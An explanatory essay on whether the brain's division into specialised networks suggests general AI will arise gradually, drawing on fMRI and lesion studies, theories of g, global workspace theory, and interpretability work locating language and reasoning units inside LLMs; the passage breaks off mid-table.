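# AI systems and the organisation of the human brain: whether the two can be compared, and whether general intelligence arises gradually

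## What does the argument claim, and what would a sharp threshold be?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, a design loosely based on the brain. Such networks now write, translate, recognise images and produce computer code. Researchers disagree about how far these systems are from general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. They also disagree about whether AI will reach it gradually or all at once. An AI system with general intelligence at about human level is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary.

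Some people cite the brain as evidence that general intelligence will arise gradually. They take the human mind to be a set of specialised systems working together, and since neural networks already do many of the same jobs, they expect general intelligence to come from improving the parts and connecting them. Their opponents think current models lack something, and that ability will jump when somebody supplies it.

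### Networks, loss and training compute

The borrowing goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts tried to describe how the nervous system works by treating each brain cell, or neuron, as a logic device that either turns on or does not. In doing so they accidentally laid the foundation of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A model neuron, the unit of a modern network, is nearly as simple. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A single model neuron can do almost nothing, but millions of them in layers can tell a dog from a car with the right weights.

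Training is the search for those weights. A program starts with random weights. It runs examples through the network, computes a single number, the loss, that measures how badly the network did, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns in this way to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and reason. If the next word in a sentence is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Training for prediction lowers the average loss over a vast amount of text. This loss measures how well the model predicts text, which is related to how useful the model is but not the same.

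Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, by the figure that Jacob Cannell uses. Cannell, who runs a marketplace for rented computing power and has written for years about brains and AI, also estimates the "training compute" of the human language areas. He arrives at about 10²² operations over some thirty years of life when he counts only the signals that brain cells send. In a 2022 forum post he gave 10²⁴ for the same tissue, because he counted the arithmetic that ordinary chips would need to imitate it. The hundredfold gap comes entirely from the choice of what to count.

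### The four steps

The argument for gradual arrival runs as follows.

1. The human brain is many specialised systems working together.
2. Neural networks already do many of the subtasks that those systems do.
3. Engineers can join such networks into one general system.
4. Biological minds changed by degrees, so no sharp threshold separates current models from general intelligence.

In this argument, a sharp threshold is a point where a small change in a system produces a large jump in general ability.

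Step 1 has many defenders. *How to evolve a brain* (2022), an essay, describes the brain as "fundamentally composed of many different specialized units" and likens those units to the parts of a distributed computer system, each with its own inputs and outputs. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a stricter version, in which a system is modular if its parts are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. Typically each part specialises, exchanges information only when needed, and can do its job largely alone. Salatiello's most detailed example is movement, where circuits in the spinal cord hold reusable patterns of muscle activity, the cerebellum estimates the state of the body, the basal ganglia estimate costs, and the cortex drives the centres below it. Movement is a favourable example, though, and reasoning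 may not divide up as neatly.

Cannell accepts that the brain has specialised regions but disputes where they come from. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he argues that the brain is one general learning system rather than a set of modules built by evolution. A reader replied that the layout of regions is mostly consistent across people and even across species, and that damage to a region can cause a specific disability, such as face blindness, that people often never fully overcome. On layout, Cannell answers that a general learner will arrive at similar solutions when it gets similar inputs and goals. Step 1 is compatible with either view, since it requires only that the adult brain has specialised regions. Step 3 is weaker if Cannell is right, because a brain whose regions all developed together within one learner is no precedent for combining parts that different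 people built separately.

For step 2, Cannell again makes the boldest claim. He holds that the brain's language areas and LLMs perform mostly the same computations on very different hardware, "because the task itself determines the solution". He once called this uncontroversial, then admitted that the word was a bit tongue-in-cheek and that he meant a narrow match between LLMs and the language areas, not the whole brain. In his 2022 post, he also ranks a version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for images and text, somewhere between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human.

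*The brain versus AI* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2024) describes experimental support for a match of this kind. Researchers showed the same eight categories of image to monkeys and to an image-recognition network. A weighted sum of signals from the network's higher layers accurately reproduced the activity in the monkeys' higher visual areas. This is good evidence that the two systems sort images in a related way, but it covers only one subtask, and step 2 concerns many.

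Joining the parts (step 3) is easy to write down. In Salatiello's notation a modular model is

f(x) = g(r(x)),

where x is the input, r is a routing function that chooses which modules should run, and g is a function that combines their outputs, often by a weighted sum. Show such a system a photograph of a restaurant bill and ask how to split it, and r should wake a module for reading images and one for arithmetic, while g should merge their results into an answer. The notation also shows where the difficulty sits. Someone has to find an r and a g that still work on a task that nobody had in mind when building the modules, and that is most of what people mean by "general".

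Salatiello argues for modules using the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every problem. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones without any structure, while a general intelligence only has to cope with problems that occur in the actual world.

An exchange in an online forum illustrates the disagreement over step 3. A sceptic granted that you can keep adding modules to an AI for driving, walking and playing the guitar, but objected that when somebody needs to talk to it, you have to write a conversation module, and the driving module hasn't made that any easier. Another participant replied that human intelligence evolved in exactly this way, from a fish brain that could swim, with lots of modules added haphazardly. The sceptic's side answered that evolution and engineers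 work differently, and that evolution took three million years. The reply was that nobody has evidence that general intelligence is anything more than a large collection of specialised modules.

That last reply shifts the burden of proof without meeting it. But the sceptic's example is also outdated, because in it engineers write the conversation module by hand, whereas LLMs learned conversation from text. The point about transfer still holds. A collection of skills counts as general intelligence only if having some of them helps with the next.

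Cannell compares scaling up GPT-3 alone to scaling up the brain's language areas alone, and says that neither would lead to AGI. In the 2022 post he also doubts that merely stitching existing models together will produce AGI, and allows that it may take new algorithms.

Step 4 rests on history. Cannell contrasts two explanations of what makes humans special. One is culture, meaning mental programs that we acquire through language and that became possible once brains were large enough. The other is a new piece of brain architecture, a "core of generality" that other animals lack. He favours culture, which suits the gradual view because, on that explanation, the brain only had to grow. But Cannell, a leading defender of smooth scaling, still believes in a critical point, which he places in culture rather than brain architecture. He writes that once early humans could pass on technology reliably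 enough, a feedback loop took hold like a nuclear chain reaction.

Steps 1 to 3 could all be true and step 4 still be false. For example, a general mind might need ten parts, and the first nine alone might give only a set of separate skills. Even if every part improved slowly for decades, adding the tenth would still cross a sharp threshold.

Opponents of the argument hold that general intelligence depends on an ingredient that current models lack. *Foom & Doom 1* describes this ingredient as a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. On this view, ability will jump soon after somebody finds it, no matter how smoothly today's systems improve before then.

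### Gradual in what?

People on both sides use "gradual" or "slow" to mean different things. They may mean that ability rises smoothly with training compute, so that a little more compute gives a little more ability. They may mean that it rises smoothly over calendar time, so that next year's systems are only somewhat better than this year's. Or they may be talking about effects on the world, such as changes in jobs, income and accidents.

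An invented example pulls these apart. Let a system's score on a broad test of office work follow the rule

score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 10²³),

where C is training compute, so that every tenfold increase adds ten points. A firm uses the system to process invoices. As long as the score is below 75 a clerk has to check everything, which takes as long as doing the work, and the firm saves nothing. From 75 upwards it can do without the check. For six years developers raise compute tenfold every three years; then an investor pays for a run a hundred times larger.

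| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Invoices processed without a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²³ | 40 | none |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | 50 | none |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 60 | none |
| 7 | 10²⁷ | 80 | all |

The score rises in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. Plotted against time, it rises by about 3.3 points a year and then by 20 points in a single year. The firm's accounts barely change for six years and then change abruptly, although moving from a score of 74 to 76 takes only about 1.6 times the compute. None of this is a sharp threshold, because 10 per cent more compute adds the same 0.4 points everywhere on the line. A sharp threshold would be a break in the line, for instance if the extra 10 per cent lifted the score from 60 to 90 across unrelated kinds of work.

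In the model behind *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, capabilities increase continuously with training compute and with better algorithms. It is uncertain how many years it will take to reach AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, possibly as many systems rather than one. That time can be short even if capabilities rise smoothly with compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a plain-language account of such forecasts, explains that early AI systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last stages go by much faster than the first.

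"Takeoff speed" has two meanings. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses it for the time between AI that has a huge impact while still below human level and AI at human level. The book *Superintelligence* uses it for the time from human level to far beyond it, so two people could agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff was slow.

Someone who calls progress gradual should therefore name the measure in advance. One critic in an online debate gives the example of the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Its playing strength may well have risen steadily inside DeepMind, its developer, from 2014 to 2018, while everyone outside saw a sudden jump. The critic complains that, after the event, you can always find some metric, group or period for which a straight line fits. That complaint is fair, but you can also pick a measure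 on which any improvement looks like a jump.

Step 4 has this problem. When people say that biological minds changed by degrees, they usually mean over very many generations, but the conclusion about AI concerns what happens when developers change a system slightly. A process can take a long time and still contain a sharp threshold, if it approaches the threshold slowly.

### Alike at which level?

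"Like the brain" is as vague as "gradual". Cronin (2014) notes in *It works like the brain. So?* that the label usually isn't a lie but isn't very informative, because nobody knows which features of the brain matter for how it computes.

A scheme best known from the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) helps here. Marr held that we can study any device that processes information at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what it is made of. His example was a cash register. It adds prices, perhaps by writing numbers in decimal digits and carrying from right to left, and it may use gears or transistors. Two registers can perform the same computation with different procedures and materials.

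Cronin's examples fit this scheme. The Blue Brain project, which had more than a billion dollars in funding, tried to copy the brain's material, with many types of simulated neuron and realistic wiring. Google's deep-learning systems of the time kept units called neurons but dropped the cell types, shapes and individual electrical pulses of real ones. IBM's question-answering system Watson had no neurons and resembled the brain only in procedure, because its candidate answers competed until one won, and brains contain that sort of competition at many levels.

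Each step of the argument requires a different degree of similarity between AI systems and the brain. The claim that the brain is many specialised systems is about the brain alone. It links the level of computation to the level of physical material, with different tissue doing different jobs.

The claim that networks already do comparable subtasks depends only on what they compute. If a network recognises faces, it does not matter for this step that it runs on silicon or learned to do so differently from the brain, as networks often do. Ohmae and Ohmae discuss AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with 84 per cent correct when older methods could not pass 75. It learned from labels written by people, which included cat faces but not human faces, and it developed units for cat faces but none specifically for human faces. A network that learned without labels, as the visual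 cortex mostly does, developed both.

Joining networks requires a procedure for communication, because one part can use another's output only if it can interpret the form of that output. *How to evolve a brain* argues that neuroscience has paid hardly any attention to how the brain's modules, each with its own way of representing information, interpret one another's outputs. What the networks are made of hardly matters here, except for speed and cost.

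The step from biological history to AI requires the argument's strongest assumption, that ability responds to small changes in a machine much as it responded to small changes in brains. This is plausible if brains and machines learn by similar procedures, and doubtful otherwise. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* raises the same doubt about the step from today's AI to tomorrow's. It argues that the algorithms inside LLMs need not be those of an AGI, just as studying the hand-written computer opponents in the shooting games of the 2000s would not show what algorithms an LLM uses. If that is right, smooth progress in LLMs would tell us little about the arrival of a system that works differently.

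## Is human general intelligence the work of one brain system or of many?

Neuroscientists can test step 1 of the argument, that the human brain is many specialised systems working together, by scanning healthy people and examining people with brain injuries. Both methods confirm that the brain has specialised systems, but they also suggest that it has a system people use for almost any hard problem. If so, the brain is a weaker precedent for a general intelligence made only of specialised systems.

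### How a scan finds a network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where brain cells work harder. Almost any task makes much of the brain work harder, so researchers scan a person during two tasks that differ in one respect and subtract one result from the other. A localiser is a short scan of this kind that finds a particular network in one person's brain.

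The usual localiser for language compares brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In the version in *The Extended Language Network*, the participant sees twelve real or made-up words, one at a time, for 450 milliseconds each, then presses a button when a drawing of a hand appears, which helps them stay alert. The scan takes about twelve minutes. Both conditions involve recognising letters and sounding them out, so subtracting the made-up-word activity from the sentence activity leaves the activity involved in retrieving the meanings of words and combining them into sentences. The areas that do this lie mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes (the front and sides of the brain), on the left in most people.

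*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports that sentences engaged much the same brain areas whether people had to press a button, remember the words or answer questions about the content. The more demanding tasks also engaged a second network, which responded more to difficulty and less to language.

This second network is the multiple-demand network. Researchers find it by comparing brain activity during hard and easy versions of a task, such as remembering eight or four positions in a grid of twelve squares. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, describe nine patches, mostly in the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes behind them, that become more active for a wide range of demands. The team includes John Duncan, the neuroscientist most closely associated with the network. They propose that the network holds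 a model of the current task, in which the goal, the rules and the things in view each have their role. Because the patches are widely spread, they have access to many kinds of information, and strong connections between them let the network combine it. Two macaques that solved a simple maze also showed widespread extra activity, but they had a single patch on the side of the frontal lobe where humans have several, and only one of the animals showed activity in the parietal lobe.

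Two other networks deal with particular subjects. The theory-of-mind network becomes active when people reason about what others think. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher identified it in 2003 by comparing stories about a false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of something that misrepresents the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. The other network deals with intuitive physics. In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues showed people films of unstable towers of blocks and asked either which way the tower would fall or which colour of block was more common. The films were the same for both questions, so the difference in activity came from the question. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that virtually every healthy human brain has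 the same broad organisation, and they report similar divisions inside LLMs.

*Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* reports that eight demanding tasks mostly engaged three networks, whose patches are interleaved in the frontal lobe. One network took part in all eight tasks, the second in five and the third in four. The multiple-demand network may therefore be several networks that often work together.

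### What brain damage shows

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but those areas may not be necessary for it. Injuries are better evidence of which areas are necessary, because researchers can see what a person can no longer do after an area is damaged.

Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested arithmetic in three men with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. All three had large injuries in the left half of the brain. The men understood the words "lion", "hunted" and "man" but could not tell whether the lion had hunted the man or the man the lion. They had no such trouble with 52 − 11 and 11 − 52, where order matters in much the same way.

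*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* adds evidence from two people whose injuries covered most of the language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, yet both could still make sense of events shown in pictures. Language areas in healthy people respond to such pictures, so brain scans alone would have suggested that the task depends on language.

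*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) concludes from such evidence that language and thought can each survive damage to the other. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* disputes this on the grounds that most of the patients in the classic cases had lost grammar but could still match single words to pictures, and may have kept some inner speech. Patients who also fail at matching words to pictures reason badly.

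Evidence from other patients is also mixed. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe form, who fell into three groups. The first had almost normal abilities outside language, the second had trouble with attention and recognition, and the third had severe impairments throughout. The first group is the most informative, because a person who has lost both language and reasoning may have an injury that covers two neighbouring systems. But if the dissenters are right about inner speech, even this group does not settle whether reasoning depends on language.

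The evidence on the multiple-demand network concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without much help from prior knowledge. Testing whether the network supports this ability is hard because multiple-demand and language areas lie side by side in the frontal lobe, in slightly different places in each person. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues scanned 63 healthy people with a multiple-demand localiser and 220 with a language localiser, and used the scans to map how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each network. They laid the brain injuries of 80 patients over both maps and added up the probabilities to estimate the damage to each network. They then compared each patient's scores on two puzzle tests with the scores expected from the patient's age and estimated IQ before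 the injury.

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. More damage to the multiple-demand network went with a greater loss of fluid intelligence (r = −0.304), but damage to the language network had almost no relation to it (r = 0.043). The researchers also tested verbal fluency by asking patients for as many words as possible beginning with a given letter. Damage to the language network predicted worse scores (r = −0.275), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not. These effects are modest. Squaring −0.304 gives about 0.09, so damage to the multiple-demand network accounts for only about nine per cent of the variation between patients in loss of fluid intelligence. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so its results do not address the objection about patients who have lost language altogether.

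Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues in London got a different result in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022). They gave 227 patients with brain injuries and 165 healthy people Raven's matrices, a test in which you choose the shape that completes a pattern. Only patients with frontal injuries did worse than healthy people, and those with right frontal injuries did worst. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, got a similar result with a test of analogies between sets of numbers.

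| Group | Raven's matrices, correct out of 12 (Cipolotti and colleagues) | Analogies, per cent correct (Mole and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.67 | 79.4 |
| Left frontal injury | 7.71 | 73.2 |
| Right frontal injury | 6.49 | 63.2 |
| Left injury elsewhere | 8.00 | 78.6 |
| Right injury elsewhere | 8.14 | 76.4 |

In the same study, patients with left frontal injuries did worse than patients with right frontal injuries on verbal fluency and a colour-naming task, two tests that depend on the left frontal lobe. So it matters where in the frontal lobes the injury is, and the right-sided result doesn't simply reflect worse injuries on that side.

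Cipolotti and colleagues also report that neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network affected scores on Raven's matrices. Two features of the study weaken this evidence against Duncan's view. Only 23 of the 176 patients compared had no damage to the network. The researchers also measured extent as the share of each injury that fell inside the network, so a tiny injury wholly inside it counted as more extensive than a large one half inside it, even if the large one had destroyed far more of the network. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of damage instead. The two groups disagree mainly about the parietal lobes. An older study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), supports Duncan's view. It found that general intelligence depended on areas in both the frontal and parietal lobes and on the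 fibres connecting them.

Duncan also offers an explanation for why frontal injuries often leave a patient's IQ unchanged. According to *Binet's Error*, he points out that IQ tests measure knowledge as well as fluid intelligence. People with frontal damage may understand and remember a set of instructions and still fail to follow them. But the loss of fluid intelligence does not explain all their difficulties. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, note that this loss predicts poor performance on several classic laboratory tests of planning and control, but not on a more lifelike task. Everyday life therefore seems to require some ability that tests of fluid intelligence do not measure.

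On either account, unfamiliar problems of very different kinds depend on the same limited set of brain areas. That does not fit the idea that every area is specialised for a particular subject.

### Why scores on unlike tests go together

Psychologists came to the same question by studying mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls this one of the best-established findings in psychology. Charles Spearman, who first described it in the early twentieth century, used a statistical method that reduces many test scores to a few underlying numbers, called factors. The factor that accounts for what all the tests share is called g. Later researchers added factors for narrower groups of tests, such as visual ones, but these factors also correlate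 with one another, so g remains at the top of the hierarchy.

Spearman thought that g was a single ability, a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. Others have since proposed mental speed as the common cause. On either view, scores on different tests correlate because people differ in one general capacity.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general capacity. Suppose that the mind has N independent processes, all equally variable from person to person, and that a test score is the sum of the processes the test uses. One test uses a random fraction p of them and another a random fraction q. On average the tests share pqN processes. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

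r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

With 1,000 processes and p = q = 0.5, each test uses 500 processes and any two tests share about 250, so the expected correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. Spearman's method would yield a substantial g from these scores, although no process in this imaginary mind is general.

Thomson's result means that correlations between tests cannot prove that a general ability exists. But his model has two weaknesses as a theory of the brain. First, it requires each test to draw on a large part of the mind, because if each used a tenth of the processes, the expected correlation would be only 0.1. Second, it treats all processes as alike, so an injury of a given size should harm reasoning about equally wherever it occurs, but the studies of patients show that location matters a great deal.

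Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but drops the assumption that all processes are alike. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that tests sample some processes much more often than others, mainly the executive processes, which control attention and working memory. But according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, no single process is necessary for every question on every test, so the theory does not include a general ability.

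In the theory's mathematical form, as *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains, a strong process can make up for a weak one within the same subject, such as language, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a person solving a spatial puzzle has a 0.9 chance of keeping attention on it, a 0.5 chance of keeping the goal in mind and a 0.9 chance of handling the shapes correctly. Multiplying these gives their chance of solving it, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 0.45, while a 0.9 chance of keeping the goal in mind would raise it to 0.73. The same weakness would also lower this person's scores on verbal and numerical tests, and this shared effect produces correlations between scores on the different tests.

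On this theory g is a summary, like a price index, which summarises prices without causing them. Some evidence from brain scans supports this view. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* describes simulations, based on scans, in which g appeared because single tasks engaged several brain networks at once. The lesion evidence also fits process overlap theory better than Thomson's model, because executive processes depend heavily on the frontal lobes. It doesn't rule out Spearman's view, since a single ability could reside in the multiple-demand network, which is roughly how Duncan reads the evidence.

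If process overlap theory is right, improving a system's specialised parts will achieve little while its executive processes are weak, and improving the executive processes will raise performance across many subjects at once. Performance would still rise smoothly as those processes improved, but someone who watched only test scores could mistake the rise for a sudden jump.

The g factor is also a narrower measure of general intelligence than its name suggests, because it describes differences between people. If every healthy adult carried out some mental process equally well, that process would add nothing to the correlations between test scores, however much human intelligence depended on it.

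### Did evolution build the specialists, or does learning?

Adult brains have specialised networks, but this doesn't show how those networks arose. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, prominent defenders of evolved modules, describe the mind as a "crowded zoo" of programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. On this view, a new ability usually requires new machinery, which takes a long time to evolve.

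The rival view goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1970s he pointed out that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has a similar layered structure almost everywhere, and proposed that every part performs the same basic operation on whatever input it receives. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presents a version of this idea in which the genome supplies the learning procedure, the reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest.

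Cannell's case rests partly on how little information the genome can hold. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so even if all of it described the brain, there would be only one bit for about every 17,000 connections. Evolution therefore cannot have specified a large brain connection by connection. But this does not rule out evolved modules, because a short rule can produce a complicated structure, and a module might need only a slight initial bias that learning then develops.

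Experiments are stronger evidence. Around 2000, researchers redirected the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed detectors for edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people learn to find their way by the echoes of clicks, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. Han and colleagues mention children who had half of the brain removed to treat epilepsy and developed close to normal abilities, so the remaining half can take over work it would not normally do.

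Cannell explains the consistent layout of brains by saying that similar inputs lead to similar specialised areas. On this account, evolution still determines which area receives which inputs, and that is a large part of the division of labour. The rewiring experiments concern sight and hearing, so they are weaker evidence about the theory-of-mind or multiple-demand networks, whose inputs nobody has redirected in this way.

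Even a brain that learns almost everything needs some built-in preferences. Cannell gives the example of taste: infants have basic taste detectors and a simple innate scale of what is pleasant, and learning refines both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the cerebellum and several deeper structures, about 96 per cent of the brain by volume, and in his view it starts life knowing nothing useful. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, small structures deep in the brain whose circuits the genome largely specifies. It produces hunger, pain and other drives, and sends signals that train the learning subsystem.

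For example, when a child touches a hot stove, the steering subsystem produces the pain without any learning. The learning subsystem then links the pain to the sights that came before it, so the child later pulls back on seeing a glowing ring.

The exact boundary between what is learned and what is innate is uncertain. Learning begins before birth, so it is hard to show that any part of the cortex starts from nothing. Byrnes also uses the idea of a single learning algorithm to argue that human-level AI could arrive abruptly.

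### How specialists share what they know

Whether specialists evolve or develop through learning, they have to exchange information. The best-known account of this exchange is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run at the same time, mostly outside our awareness. They compete for a workspace that can hold very little at once. When one wins, its content becomes available to all the others, each of which can respond, and the competition starts again.

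Suppose you are reading and smell smoke. Your attention shifts from the sentence to the smell. Memory can now supply the pan you left on the stove, the language system can produce a shout, and the motor systems can get you out of the chair. These systems need no prior arrangement for dealing with burning pans because they all receive the same information.

In Salatiello's formula, r chooses which modules run and g combines their results. Global workspace theory offers one rule for both jobs: competition selects the information that matters, and every module receives it and contributes what it can. According to Cannell, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, route information between areas. He compares them to a computer's central processor. Global workspace theory is more decentralised because no part has to determine in advance which module should handle a problem.

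The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues propose that brain cells with long fibres, especially in the frontal and parietal lobes, do this by passing the winning content around the brain. If you flash a word so briefly that people don't notice it, areas for vision and reading still respond. When people do notice the word, activity also spreads to frontal and parietal areas. These areas overlap with the multiple-demand network, which Duncan's group thinks combines information into a model of the task, so the two theories may partly describe the same system.

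In 2025 a large group of laboratories published the results of a test that supporters of global workspace theory and of a rival theory had designed together. The workspace theory predicted a burst of frontal activity when a picture disappeared from view, and the researchers mostly did not find it. Frontal areas also carried less detail about what people saw than the theory implied. The idea of broadcasting could survive these results, because they count mainly against one version of where and when broadcasting happens.

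Even if the theory is right, it explains only how one specialised system's output reaches the others, not how they interpret it.

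## Do artificial neural networks develop a brain-like division of labour?

If specialisation can develop through learning, it should also appear in artificial networks whose units have no preassigned jobs. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks developed separate parts for each without being designed to. Han and colleagues cite this result and one from 2019, in which a simple network that learned many tasks developed groups of units that each worked on only one task.

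LLMs are a harder test because their basic training has a single task, predicting text, and the passages aren't labelled by what they involve, such as arithmetic or gossip. Several teams have looked for a division of labour inside LLMs, and they disagree, partly because they compared parts of different sizes.

### Giving an LLM a language localiser

The most direct approach is to give a model the language localiser, the test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the human brain. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 LLMs, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each twelve words long. They recorded every unit's activation, the number it passes on, and selected the 1 per cent of units that most reliably responded more to sentences than to made-up words. In a model with 131,072 units, that is 1,311.

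They then set those units to zero in ten of the models. The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top language units, one model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", while losing the same number of randomly chosen units did almost no harm. Removing the top language units clearly lowered scores on grammar tests, even when they made up just one unit in 800. The language units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as the human language network does.

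The same method worked much less well for other abilities. Only three of the ten models had units that were specifically necessary for reasoning, and only four had such units for social inference.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) disputes even the language result. A unit's activation is seldom exactly zero, so forcing it to zero can do damage simply by putting the network in a state that did not occur in training. Some units also have activations up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding those activations can ruin a model. A localiser that looks for large differences may pick out these units whether or not they have anything to do with language. The test used by AlKhamissi and colleagues divides each difference by how much the unit varies, which should reduce this bias but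 does not exclude such units.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that can still do a task when the researchers feed misleading values to the rest of the network. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (weights). Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The other five used language to do something else, such as keeping track of which object is in which box.

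The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that at least one of them contains. If two circuits of 100 connections share 20, they contain 180 different connections between them, so their overlap is 20/180, or 11 per cent. If LLMs had one language network, as people do, the circuits for the five language-form tasks would overlap heavily. Their median overlap was only 15 per cent, against 11 per cent between the circuits for a language-form task and one of the other tasks.

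A second comparison showed a clearer division. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on another task and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. The median was 11 per cent between language-form tasks and 14 per cent between the other tasks, but only 1 to 5 per cent between the two groups. So the groups differ, but 11 per cent is far below what a single network that handles every kind of grammar would be expected to recover.

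### From a pair of sentences to a set of neurons

Han and colleagues kept the idea of misleading values but traced individual neurons, in much larger models and with finer categories. They tested six openly available models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These domains correspond, in order, to the human brain networks for language, demanding tasks, intuitive physics and theory of mind.

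Their method, attribution patching, estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer. It starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers.

1. Take "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". Keep the pair only if the model gets both right.
2. Run both prompts through the model and record every neuron's activation just before the answer.
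3. Calculate how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after the first prompt, and how much this preference would change if a given neuron's activation rose slightly. That rate of change is the gradient.
4. Multiply the neuron's difference in activation between the two prompts by its gradient.

In symbols, the score of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × gradientᵢ,

where z is the activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a gradient of 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A second neuron with the same activations but a gradient of zero scores nothing, because it detects the plural but has no influence on the verb. A third neuron with a large gradient but the same activation after both prompts also scores nothing, because it influences the verb without carrying any information about the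 subject.

Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, often a thousand or more, and kept the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent. That is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They used the gradient to estimate the scores for all neurons at once, on the assumption that the effect of a large change is proportional to that of a small one. Swapping neurons one at a time would be more exact, but it would take a separate run for each of the 1.3 million neurons in even the smallest model.

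The researchers then tested the estimates by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons to the activations they have on the other prompt in the pair. For example, they might show the model "The keys on the table" and set the top neurons for addition to their values for "The key on the table". If the model still answers "are", the addition neurons do not matter for this grammar task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

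| Domain | Tasks | Overlap with tasks in the same domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
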